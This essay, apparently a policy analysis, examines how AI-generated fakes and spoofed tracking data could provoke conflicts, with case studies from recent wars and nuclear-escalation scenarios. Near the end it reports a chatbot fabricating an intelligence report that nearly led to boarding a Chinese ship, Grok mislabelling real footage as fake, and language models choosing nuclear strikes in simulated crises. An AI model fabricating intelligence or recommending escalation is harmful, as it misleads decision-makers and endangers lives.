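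Creating the false warship tracks did not require AI. Bergman thinks they may have come from a simulator like one that an online sailing game had used. The game's organisers fed the positions of imaginary yachts into a public tracking site, and other data services passed them on. The webcam disproved the Sevastopol voyage almost in real time, but some earlier tracks went unexplained for most of a year.

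Most people who falsify positions now want to hide something. FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026) describes the Russian tanker *Pirop*, which transmitted positions about 800 km apart on 27 August 2026. On 3 November a business jet flew from Rome to Tehran under an identity that matched no known aircraft, and an Italian tracking website noticed it the same day (Cenciotti, *Mystery Flight From Rome to Tehran*, 2026).

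Borrowing a real identity is more useful to a provocateur than inventing one. Reuters reported in February 2026 that a large Chinese military drone had posed as other aircraft on at least 23 flights, most of them over the South China Sea. On one flight it appeared as a British Typhoon fighter, then switched through three other identities in about 20 minutes. On another it posed as a Belarusian cargo plane while the real plane was in the air. Analysts told Reuters the false identities were unlikely to fool military radar fully but could waste time and cause confusion in a conflict.

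### What AI adds

AI helps mainly by making several kinds of fake evidence agree. Suppose Kestria wants the world to believe that an Orland gunboat shelled a Vesk lighthouse. It would need a ship's track, a satellite image of the damage, a fisherman's phone video and perhaps an intercepted radio call. The smoke has to blow the same way in the video and the satellite image, the shadows have to fit the time on the ship's track, and the voice on the radio has to use the right call sign. Faking all this once took specialists in each medium. A small team with current AI tools could produce all four and use the same tools to check them for contradictions.

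The known fakes were much less ambitious, mostly single pictures or single tracks, and analysts exposed many of them by finding one other source that contradicted them. No forger is publicly known to have produced a consistent set of fakes across several kinds of sensor. AI also introduces its own errors, such as the buildings that changed shape in Bahrain.

Forgeries that are consistent with each other may still contradict what Vesk can see for itself. AI can't give Kestria access to Vesk's coastal radar or stop the lighthouse keeper from answering Vesk's calls.

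### Why it is hard to make independent sensors agree

An optical satellite records reflected sunlight, so cloud blocks its view. A radar satellite sends out radio pulses and records what bounces back, even in darkness or bad weather. An antenna picks up only what a ship transmits. To fake a ship convincingly on all three, a forger would have to corrupt three separate systems, usually with different owners, so that they showed the same ship in the same place at the same minute. The forger would rarely know in advance when each satellite would take an image.

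Bergman's check on the American survey ship USNS *Bruce C. Heezen* shows how well this can work. AIS data showed the 100-metre ship crossing the North Sea on 18 September 2020. A European radar satellite image of the spot showed two Norwegian trawlers, 35 and 27 metres long, but no *Heezen*. Since the satellite detected these smaller ships, it could not simply have missed the *Heezen*.

Large events leave traces that many people can look for. When online images seemed to show the terminal at Niamey airport in Niger on fire, the satellite company Vantor confirmed that the images were fake by checking its own pictures. After posts claimed that an Iranian missile had brought down a satellite, Full Fact's *Fake crash picture shared with false claims* pointed out that such an attack would probably have scattered debris that companies and governments could detect.

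Small objects are harder to rule out. A clear picture with no aircraft carrier in it proves that the carrier was elsewhere, but a clear picture of a riverbank with no boats visible proves less if Orland could have hidden them under trees.

Satellites also have to be overhead at the right time. The European radar satellites that Bergman used imaged each place in Europe about every other day, and many of the suspect tracks had no matching picture. One suspect track put the destroyer USS *Roosevelt* four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad, but too briefly for any satellite to have photographed the area. If Vesk relies on a satellite that passes once every 48 hours, at a time unrelated to the crisis, the chance of a pass in the six hours between midnight and dawn is 6/48, or about 13%. With four such satellites on unrelated schedules, the chance of at least one pass rises to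 1 − (7/8)⁴, or about 41%. Vesk might find out sooner by sending a patrol to the riverbank.

### Where the protection thins

A great power can compare data from its own satellites, radars, aircraft and intercepts. A poorer state may have one coastal radar and a subscription to satellite images, and an armed group may have only the internet. Both depend on companies or allies, who can stop sharing. During the 2026 Iran war, many commercial satellite companies restricted public access to detailed images to prevent their use in aiming weapons. DW found that fabricated images increasingly took their place. An X account used stolen logos to pose as MizarVision, a satellite intelligence company in Shanghai, and posted fake images of burning oil fields.

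Commercial satellite images can also restrain a government that does not want its claims checked. In 2019 India said that its air force had killed 300 people at a militant camp in Balakot, Pakistan. Reuters obtained satellite images that showed the buildings almost unchanged from the year before, according to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*.

Public tracking data is also prone to circular reporting, because ship-tracking websites pass data on to each other, as they did with the imaginary yachts. If Vesk's analysts see the same Orland gunboat on three of these sites, they may be counting one false report three times.

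Software that collects public data and alerts officers could repeat this mistake faster than people would. Johnson's scenario of false missile-launcher movements on mapping platforms works only if someone's analysis uses data from those platforms. Byman and colleagues raise the related possibility that an adversary could feed false information to authoritarian governments whose AI systems already reflect their own political biases. There is no public case of a military system raising an alarm over planted data of this kind. Software can also help detect false data, and an automated search found most of the phantom warships. The risk depends heavily on whether the software records each item's source, so that an officer can see when an alert rests on one website.

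False navigation signals could cause an incident that cross-checking sensor data would not expose as a deception. If they led an Orland patrol boat over the boundary at night, Vesk's radar, cameras and sailors would all correctly report an Orland boat in Vesk's waters. The boat's crew would believe they were still in Orland's waters, but Vesk would think they had crossed on purpose. Another satellite picture would not correct that mistake, because it would only confirm where the boat was.

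## What have AI fakes done in recent wars and crises?

Since 2025, AI fakes have reached millions of people in wartime, and a few have reached newsrooms, a parliament and a defence ministry's official channels. There is no public evidence that any led one government to attack another. Most were propaganda for one side of a war already under way, and older tricks such as recycled footage were often as effective.

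### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir, and the two countries fought until a ceasefire on 10 May.

On 8 May a video spread that appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Somebody had laid an AI-generated voice over footage of a press conference from December 2024. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* matched the video to the original footage by the journalists in the audience, who wore the same clothes and sat in the same order. By then at least four Indian outlets, including the *Times of India*, had reported the admission, and they later removed or rewrote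 their stories. Chatterjee (2025), in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, had a forensic expert's confirmation that the video was fake by the afternoon of 9 May. Indian accounts did much to spread the video, but nobody has established who made it.

The fake Chaudhry asked for dialogue, said that Pakistan did not believe in war, and made no threats. An Indian who believed him had reason to feel proud rather than afraid, but in Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear drives the spiral.

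The table compares this video with other widely seen fakes from the crisis. Each figure is for a single post on X. Those for the stadium come from *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025), and the rest come from ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025). A Community Note is a correction written by X's users. It appears only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

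| What the post seemed to show | How it was made | Views | Community Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins | AI image | 9.6 million | None |
| Chaudhry admitting losses | AI voice over real film | 825,000 | None |
| President Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" | AI-altered video | 793,000 | In under 24 hours |
| Karachi's port after an Indian attack | Film of a plane crash in Philadelphia | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
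| Pakistan's armed forces in action | Montage with a clip from the game *Arma III* | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |

The Karachi story spread furthest, without AI. At least ten Indian news channels reported an attack on the port based on posts on X. Several outlets illustrated the story with a picture of a 2023 naval drill, and an Indian government minister, Kiren Rijiju, posted the same picture. On 9 May the port's own account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike, but the port then said that hackers had written the message. Indian television also falsely reported a military coup in Pakistan and the fall of Islamabad. An official Pakistani government account posted the *Arma III* montage.

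Khan, Raj and Khan collected 1,200 posts and found that recycled footage was the most common technique on both sides. They don't give a count for each type, so we can't tell how much rarer the AI fakes were. Of the 437 X posts they examined, 73 (about one in six) carried a Community Note.

They also argue that the false stories "fed into real-world escalation". That is plausible, but they counted posts and did not trace any military decision to one. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) followed the falsehoods across several platforms until December 2025 but did not try to measure even their effect on public opinion.

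One fake did get into an official speech, though only after the ceasefire. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had called his country's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". He was relying on a front page that was probably made with AI. Geo News found no such article in the newspaper's archived edition, and *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online*, by Full Fact, reports that the *Telegraph* confirmed this. No decision depended on the claim, but Dar's staff do not seem to have checked the real front page.

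An opinion piece in Modern Diplomacy, *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*, asserts that a more alarming fake circulated after India struck the Nur Khan air base on 10 May. It describes audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. This is just the kind of forgery a provocateur would want, but the article gives no source, and the audio may not have existed.

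Official silence made the forgers' work easier. India did not confirm until June that it had lost any jets, so for weeks nobody could settle the claims about aircraft. The managing editor of the fact-checking site BOOM told the Reuters Institute that Indian social media grew quieter for a while when Indian officials showed pictures of what their strikes had hit. That is one editor's impression, but it fits the cases above, where rumours spread when governments gave no information.

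### Iran, 2025 and 2026

When Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, supporters of both sides posted AI-made footage of successful strikes. Khan and colleagues mention a clip that appeared to show Iranian air defences bringing down an Israeli jet. An account linked to Iran's government reposted it. Alimardani and Gregory (2025) warned in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* that the deceptions were improving faster than analysts' ability to detect them.

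The volume of AI fakes grew after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* measured this by searching Community Notes, including unpublished ones, for words related to AI. More than 5,000 notes written since the war began contained such words. These notes made up 7% to 8% of the total over two months, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election.

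These figures measure how often people suspected AI, not how often anyone used it. Some notes will have labeled genuine footage as AI, and the search terms included "bot", which people also use for automated accounts. But even counting all of these, more than nine in ten disputed posts drew no mention of AI. Footage from Ukraine and from video games also circulated in this war.

Brookings cites research that traced one coordinated set of deepfakes, posted in sync with identical captions, to the Iranian government. Iran was much weaker militarily and needed American voters to tire of the war before it ran out of means to fight, so it had an obvious reason to exaggerate American losses. Fabricated attacks drew millions of views within two weeks. Nobody has shown that they changed a decision in Washington, where commanders knew which of their ships and bases Iran had hit.

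### Ukraine

Most AI fakes aimed at Ukrainians are meant to weaken their will to fight, as was the false Zelensky surrender in 2022. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender and peace talks. The deepfakes drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* describes an AI video from May in which an invented speaker told Ukrainians that their soldiers were dying so that politicians could buy villas. It reached 900,000 views. Neither article reports any effect on the Ukrainian government's actions.

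Russian units have used AI videos to claim towns they did not hold. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, identified 35 such videos, according to a November 2026 *Financial Times* report cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). In one, a soldier waves a Russian flag from a ruined building in Dobropillya, and the flag suddenly jumps so that its opposite edge is on the pole. Nearly three weeks after President Putin announced the town's capture, Ukrainian troops were still holding their lines there. Another video, published in July, shows an oversized soldier outside the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz, who then vanishes. A week later Russia's defence ministry claimed the village, but Ukraine's general staff said Russian forces were ten kilometres away.

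The institute's analyst thinks individual units made the videos on their own initiative, although the defence ministry reposted several. Their superiors were demanding advances, which gave the units a motive. A source told the *Financial Times* that each officer boasts of a capture to the one above, until the news reaches Putin, and that new orders are then issued as if Russian troops were in places where there are none.

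Of the cases since 2025, this one comes closest to a fake shaping military decisions, and the fake deceived the forgers' own commanders. But the account of the orders rests on an unnamed source, and officers could send a false report up the chain without any video. Ukraine's National Guard says that Russian soldiers also slip into villages in pairs just to film themselves with a flag. Even so, a general staff that would question a recording from a foreign agent may accept a report from its own brigade. In the invented case, a Vesk colonel who wants a war could get a fake past his superiors more easily than Kestria could.

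### Sudan

Since April 2023, Sudan's army under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces under Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. False stories are widespread in this war, but *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* found that few involved AI. Most were plain text or pictures taken out of context.

The AI fakes were mainly voice recordings. In October 2023 a TikTok account posted recordings that used a clone of former president Omar al-Bashir's voice to criticise the army's leaders. TikTok removed the account after the BBC investigated. In March 2024 Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted what he said was a recording of Burhan discussing an attack on civilians with a senior officer. Sudanese fact-checkers found that it was AI-generated but did not establish who was responsible. Another recording from that month purported to show Hemedti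 conspiring with civilian politicians before the war. Members of the public had made it as satire or as a warning about deepfakes, but others shared it as genuine and Sudan's national television broadcast it.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* classified 106 of the most-liked comments under Gould's post. About 82% expressed distrust and 9% trust, but the reasons people gave had little to do with the recording. Distrust of Gould and his motives made up 37% of the reasons, and only about 10% mentioned AI or fakery. People who reject a fake because they dislike the person who posted it may well accept one from someone they like. In another 16%, commenters accepted the recording but disputed Gould's interpretation of it. One argued that the buildings Burhan named stood near military sites, so it was better for the army to use them.

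### When people take real evidence for fake

A school in the southern port of Minab was hit on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated. Investigators later confirmed that the photograph was real.

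*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, opens with this case. The case stretches the usual idea of the liar's dividend because these accusers had no part in the strike. They distrusted a government that had spent decades dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, and the attackers got the benefit of the doubt without having to ask for it.

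Alimardani and Rigot base their argument on individual cases in Iran, Gaza and Ethiopia, not on a dataset. The cases show how people come to dismiss a real attack as staged, but they cannot show how often denial works.

Events are easier to deny when little evidence of them gets out. During the Iranian government's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had footage of the protests. Some photographs from Shiraz showed only blood on a pavement, because it was too dangerous to raise the phone any higher. Pictures like these are hard to place or date, which makes them easy to doubt.

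Real people and images have also been mistaken for AI fakes. When Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced in Gaza, was raising money for food online, Bluesky users claimed he was AI-generated, citing the garbled English embroidered on his blanket. Such text is common on cheap mass-produced textiles. Software can make the same mistake, and with more authority. Brookings notes that during the 2026 war some investigators used AI-detection tools to dismiss authentic images as fake, and that Grok, X's chatbot, labelled videos of the Israeli prime minister as deepfakes, which fed rumours about where he was.

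A fake can also discredit the real event it depicts. In April 2024 somebody used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa hospital, and the altered image circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were artificial. An investigator traced the original, but the altered version kept circulating. Two years later a pro-Israel commentator, Eyal Yakoby, posted an AI image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as a scene from the January crackdown. Alimardani and Rigot think he wanted to strengthen the case for war with Iran. Fact-checkers rightly exposed the image, but this gave the Iranian government an example it could use to cast doubt on the genuine evidence.

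Corrections usually come after people have formed an opinion. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a lie therefore needs only to create "an interval of doubt". They do not measure how long the doubt lasts or how many people it affects, and the claims that the Minab photograph was fake did not hold up.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* describes how a Sudanese politician, Mubarak Ardol, tried in 2023 to disown a leaked recording of himself and two others by saying that his opponents had made it with AI. Of 105 popular comments under his statement, 91% expressed distrust and only 2% accepted the excuse.

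The army's supporters had far more success with a claim about Hemedti. Early in the war they claimed that he was dead and that any new video of him was fake, though deepfake detection did not support this. In a survey by the fact-checking group Beam Reports, 378 people had seen a video of him since his supposed death, and about 47% of them either did not believe it was real or were not sure. Many Sudanese wanted Hemedti dead, either as punishment or because they hoped it would end the war, whereas Ardol was asking people who already disliked him to excuse him. This suggests that the dividend depends largely on whether the audience wants to believe the denial.

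The evidence is thin. Popular comments on X come from the most vocal users, and another researcher might categorize them differently. Ardol's failure may also be a poor guide to what would happen now. The most common reason people gave for rejecting his story, about a third of the total, was that AI could not have produced a conversation with private jokes, local slang and voices that talked over each other. That was a sensible argument in 2023, but it would be weaker against a guilty politician who blamed AI in late 2026.

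Distrust can also endanger people directly. In June 2025 Israel warned people to leave parts of Tehran, sometimes in the middle of the night and with inaccurate or vague descriptions of the area. AI-generated alerts and forged official messages circulated at the same time. Many Iranians trusted neither government and could not tell whether a warning was a trick or a sign that bombs were coming. Alimardani and Rigot do not say how many stayed home because of this, and some might have stayed anyway.

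Suppose Orland really shells a Vesk outpost. Vesk's generals will not doubt the attack, because they can talk to the survivors, but the allies whose help Vesk needs have only its pictures as evidence. If a third country, Kestria, wants Vesk isolated, it can post an AI-made picture of the same outpost with an obvious error, wait for someone to expose it, and let the allies wrongly conclude that Vesk faked the attack. This would be easier than forging an attack, because the picture works better if people can tell it is fake.

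### Was any of this the work of an outsider?

No case since 2025 has been shown to be an outsider's attempt to provoke two rivals into fighting, though several come close in some respects.

The timing of the fake Trump video would suit an attempt to provoke a war. It appeared by 1 May 2025, when India and Pakistan were close to war but had not begun to fight. But the video showed an American threat to act against Pakistan if Pakistan attacked India, and there is no sign that either government took it seriously. The maker is unknown and may simply have been an Indian nationalist.

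Russia has repeatedly tried to turn other countries against Ukraine. In one week of August 2026, Detector Media (2026) recorded AI images of signs in Warsaw taxis "banning" the Ukrainian language, along with false stories about Ukrainian crime and sabotage in Poland. The deepfake in which Ukrainian officials discuss paying off an American senator came from *Aydinlik*, a Turkish outlet that Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, describes as pro-Russian. A Russian hoaxer posing as a Ukrainian official also got Greece's security adviser to warn Ukraine. In each case the forger wanted two other parties to quarrel, but Russia is at war with one of them and wants it to lose its friends, which does not require Poland or Greece to fight anyone.

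The case could be missing because outsiders seldom try, try and fail, or succeed without anyone tracing the fake to them.

Such attempts are probably rare, because an outsider who is caught may unite both rivals against it, and the warring sides and their supporters already produce more inflammatory material than anyone can check. In May 2025, for example, Indian television falsely reported a coup in Islamabad, and a provocateur's fake would have had to compete with reports like that.

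It is harder to judge whether the fakes failed. The public fakes that investigators examined were often exposed within a day or so, and governments had better information than the people sharing them. But a provocateur like Kestria would give its forgery to a trusted agent rather than post it on X, so studies of social media would miss it.

Some of the known fakes may have come from outsiders. Nobody knows who made the Chaudhry video or the recording of Burhan, and Khan and colleagues treat their findings about coordinated accounts as indicative rather than conclusive. An outsider who wanted to inflame the conflict between India and Pakistan would pose as an Indian or Pakistani patriot and would look like one in public data.

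Poor attribution is more likely to hide who made a fake than what caused a war. The fighting in May 2025 followed a real massacre, the attack on Iran in 2026 was a deliberate American and Israeli campaign, and the wars in Ukraine and Sudan began before convincing fakes were easy to make. An outsider may have added to the hatred in any of these wars, but a forged video is very unlikely to have started one. Rarity is therefore probably the main reason for the gap in public fakes. For forgeries delivered in secret, the public record doesn't show whether few were tried or whether they failed.

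## Could a fabrication set off a nuclear war?

A fabrication could help set off a nuclear war, but only if other events contributed heavily. A fake video cannot make missiles appear on radar, and a leader who has seen only a video usually has time to check it. The danger is greater if the fake appears during a crisis, alongside real troop movements or a faulty sensor.

Johnson revived the idea of catalytic nuclear war, and Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, makes a similar case in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, a 2026 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Lin imagines three crises: one over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one that begins with a NATO exercise in Europe. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, explains that AI in these scenarios distorts perceptions,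 contaminates intelligence and muddles the signals nuclear powers send about their intentions. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, worries about how American officials would check a warning of attack.

The argument has three premises. Leaders may have only minutes to decide. Fakes can shape what they believe before and during those minutes. When leaders take precautions, the other side reacts, and each reaction then seems to confirm the fake.

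### Minutes to decide

An American land-based missile can reach its target within half an hour, and nobody can recall it. Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, adds that American and Russian forces are both prepared to "launch on warning", which means firing after they detect incoming missiles but before any land. An American president can give the order without consulting anyone.

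AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the usual time for a decision at 15 to 30 minutes. Newer "boost-glide" weapons manoeuvre around sensors and may stay undetected until they are much closer, which could cut that to less than ten minutes. People in a hurry also tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and had time to drop them.

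A government has another reason to hurry if it thinks an enemy could destroy its weapons first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) warns that AI may help an attacker find hidden missiles, leaving their owner to choose between using them and losing them. Some Chinese military researchers already fear this, according to a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies, described in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). A forged American plan to strike China's missiles would therefore seem to confirm what some of its audience already half believed.

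However, leaders face a deadline of minutes only when missiles seem to be in the air. A fake recording of generals plotting an attack, like the one in Johnson's hacking scenario, sets no such deadline. Even during an apparent attack, as Dumbacher acknowledges, American policy allows the president to wait until a warhead has landed, because enough American weapons would survive to retaliate. In 1960, Schelling recommended forces that could survive a first strike. Such forces are less reassuring for a country with a small arsenal, or for neighbours like India and Pakistan, whose missiles could reach each other's territory in a few minutes.

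To create the deadline, a provocateur would have to make an enemy's launches appear on the victim's own satellites or radars, which is the hardest kind of forgery. That forgery might be unnecessary if the warning system produced a false alarm on its own.

### How a fake could make a false alarm worse

Sceptics point out that warning systems do not run on social media, and they are right about detection. Satellites sense the heat of a launch and radars track objects in flight, regardless of what people post on X.

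Fabrications could still affect how officials interpret a warning. Dumbacher writes that after a warning, American officials would try to verify the attack from secret and public sources. They might look for activity at known bases, review foreign leaders' recent statements, and search social media and foreign news for accounts from the ground. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2020), a workshop report, argued that nobody could rule out the influence of social media when an American president was announcing policy on Twitter. Leaders also see fakes on their own phones, without an intelligence officer to comment on them. According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online, though there is no public sign that any of those images affected a nuclear alert.

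An alarm is more convincing in a crisis than on a calm night, so a provocateur could make a false alarm more dangerous by forging reports of a crisis, without touching the warning system. Suppose, for illustration, that a system always detects a real attack but also gives a false alarm on one night in 10,000. If its operators think the chance of an attack tonight is one in a million, an alarm should raise their estimate to about 1%. If a week of frightening reports, some of them forged, has convinced them that the chance is one in a thousand, the same alarm should raise their estimate to about 91%.

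This route depends heavily on a false alarm happening by chance during the crisis. If false alarms occur once every 10,000 nights on average, a ten-night crisis has only about a 0.1% chance of including one. A less reliable system would produce more false alarms for the provocateur to exploit, but its operators would also have more reason to doubt each one.

The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 came less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were very poor. Shortly after midnight, the satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would begin a nuclear war with five missiles and the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently registered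 on the satellites' sensors as missile launches.

Dumbacher argues that if Petrov had judged otherwise, Soviet leaders would have had reason to fire. But Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would still have had to explain why the radar showed no missiles. A good forgery could have weakened only one of his two grounds for doubt, that five missiles looked like a mistake to someone who expected hundreds. Five would have seemed more plausible to an officer who had just read a forged American plan to kill the Soviet leadership with a handful of warheads, but the forgery could not have made those warheads appear on radar.

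An officer with Petrov's doubts might find it harder to act on them if AI had interpreted the sensor data. The Irregular Warfare Center argues that newer warning systems are faster than Petrov's and that their reasoning is harder to inspect. Dumbacher wants to keep AI out of nuclear early warning altogether, partly because there has been no nuclear attack since 1945 for it to learn from. Engineers would probably have to train it on missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data. She also cites research showing that people with average knowledge of AI tend to defer to its output rather than look for errors.

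### When each side reacts to the other

In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, Johnson (2022) imagines a 2025 in which China and the United States have both rushed AI advisers into service. A spiral of fear like the one Baliga and Sjöström describe then plays out over Taiwan in less than an hour and a half.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel and sinks it |
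| 06:50 | Bots, deepfakes and false flags have inflamed the incident beyond Beijing's ability to contain it |
| 07:15 | Hackers are attacking American and Taiwanese military systems, and Chinese mobile nuclear launchers are moving |
| 07:20–07:25 | The American AI system warns of a major threat and recommends a show of force; the White House approves a bomber flight through the strait |
| 07:35–07:40 | The Chinese system reports heavy traffic between US commanders and the Pentagon, and raises its estimate of the threat |
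| 07:45–07:50 | It recommends a limited non-nuclear strike on American forces, including the base on Guam; China's leaders approve |
| 07:55 | The American system recommends a limited nuclear strike to stop the attack |

A nuclear exchange follows and kills millions of people. Afterwards nobody on either side can explain why the systems gave the advice they did.

Deepfakes appear only near the beginning of the scenario, and Johnson does not identify who made them. The collision, the launchers, the bomber and the radio traffic were all real. If an expert had exposed every deepfake at 07:30, the bomber would still have been there. The most persuasive part of the scenario is that once both sides have begun to react, proving the original evidence false no longer removes the reason for fear.

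In Johnson's story, the American system recommends a nuclear strike at 07:55, and the next sentence describes the aftermath. The story skips the last and most important step, the president agreeing to the strike. Losing aircraft and runways on Guam would be a disaster, but it would not endanger the American missile submarines, so nothing would force Washington to answer with nuclear weapons within minutes. Schelling had the same complaint about the thrillers of the 1950s.

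An AI adviser might well recommend such a strike. In simulated crises run by researchers at King's College London, language models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time. But AI Frontiers argues that real leaders would neither hand over the most important decision of their lives nor follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, because politicians are usually confident in themselves. Authoritarian rulers are even less likely to share power. Researchers who studied more than 9,000 requests for AI-related proposals from China's military found none for nuclear decisions. But according to SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, only just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

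This is a strong objection to stories in which a machine starts the war, but it is much weaker against forged evidence, because a provocateur can leave the decision to a human who believes the forgery. AI Frontiers accepts this. It dismisses the scenario in which a machine launches the weapons, but lists misperception, arms racing and shorter decision times as the ways in which AI does make nuclear war more likely. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue similarly that existing systems worsen people's blind spots and overwhelm them with information.

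The other side's reaction won't necessarily confirm the fake either. If Vesk suddenly puts its forces on alert, Orland may think Vesk is preparing to attack. But Orland knows that it has ordered nothing, so it also has reason to ask what has frightened Vesk. In Johnson's story, neither side calls the other. Slow human channels help here. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that delay can itself calm a nuclear crisis, because diplomacy between people is slower and more restrained than accelerated decision-making.

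### A false nuclear accusation

In October 2022 several governments had to respond to a false Russian claim that Ukraine was preparing to explode a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. On 23 October the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, repeated the claim in phone calls to his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts.

The United States, Britain and France jointly rejected Russia's claim as a pretext for escalation. Ukraine invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the places Russia had named, and by early November its inspectors had reported no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. Slovenia's government pointed out that one of the photographs Russia's foreign ministry had published as evidence came from Slovenia and showed smoke detectors.

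The strategist Polina Sinovets takes the episode very seriously. In Drollette's summary of her article, Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify in advance a possible Russian nuclear strike. She thinks he wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian soldiers withdrew from Kherson and the surrounding area across the Dnipro River, where Ukrainian forces might have destroyed them. The soldiers got across, and Russia used no nuclear weapon. Nobody outside the Kremlin can say whether it meant to, or whether the threat made Ukraine hold back.

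The response was fast and sensible, but it is only limited evidence about forged provocations. Russia was already at war with Ukraine and knew that its own accusation was false, so inspectors could only deprive it of an excuse. Western governments were hearing an accusation against a friend whose leaders they spoke to every day, and one against an enemy would have been harder to dismiss. Those governments also had days to respond, whereas in the nuclear scenario leaders would have only minutes.

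### When software writes the intelligence report

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an AI tool had got an intelligence report wrong. CNN revealed the episode that September (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

According to Torres (2026), in *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel*, an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced the false claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it without checking it. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake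 AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes were in the air before officials looked more closely at where the claim had come from.

One of CNN's four sources said that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required troops to board the ship, China to respond with force, and both governments to keep escalating after learning what the ship really carried. Still, the first three links in the chain succeeded inside one of the best-equipped militaries in the world, and the fourth nearly did, with a human in charge at every stage.

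There is no evidence that anyone planted false information for the chatbot to find. A provocateur could try, though, because so much of what such tools read is public. War on the Rocks reports that American military planners increasingly depend on social media and online news, which AI-made material can contaminate. Lin's essay *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), extracted by the Genetic Literacy Project, describes a flood of "plausible but false leads that analysts must treat as potentially meaningful". Summarising software is an obvious way to cope with so many leads, but it could pass the false ones on.

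It could also make them more believable. Anyone who read the forged Macron–Burnham transcript could see its clumsy English and obscure source, but a summary might say only that the French and British leaders had reportedly agreed to prolong the war. If Kestria planted the same claim about Orland's army on a dozen obscure websites, Vesk's software might combine these poor forgeries into one competent paragraph, in the same format as every other report the general staff receives.

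Labelling machine-generated intelligence would help somewhat. Dumbacher notes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, does this, and she wants other agencies to adopt a common standard. Readers would then know that software wrote a paragraph, but not that all its sources came from one forger, so someone would still have to check the sources.

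### Through a smaller war

A provocateur may find it easier to start or widen a regional war that then draws in nuclear powers. This could happen even if Orland and Vesk have no nuclear weapons, as long as they have allies that do.

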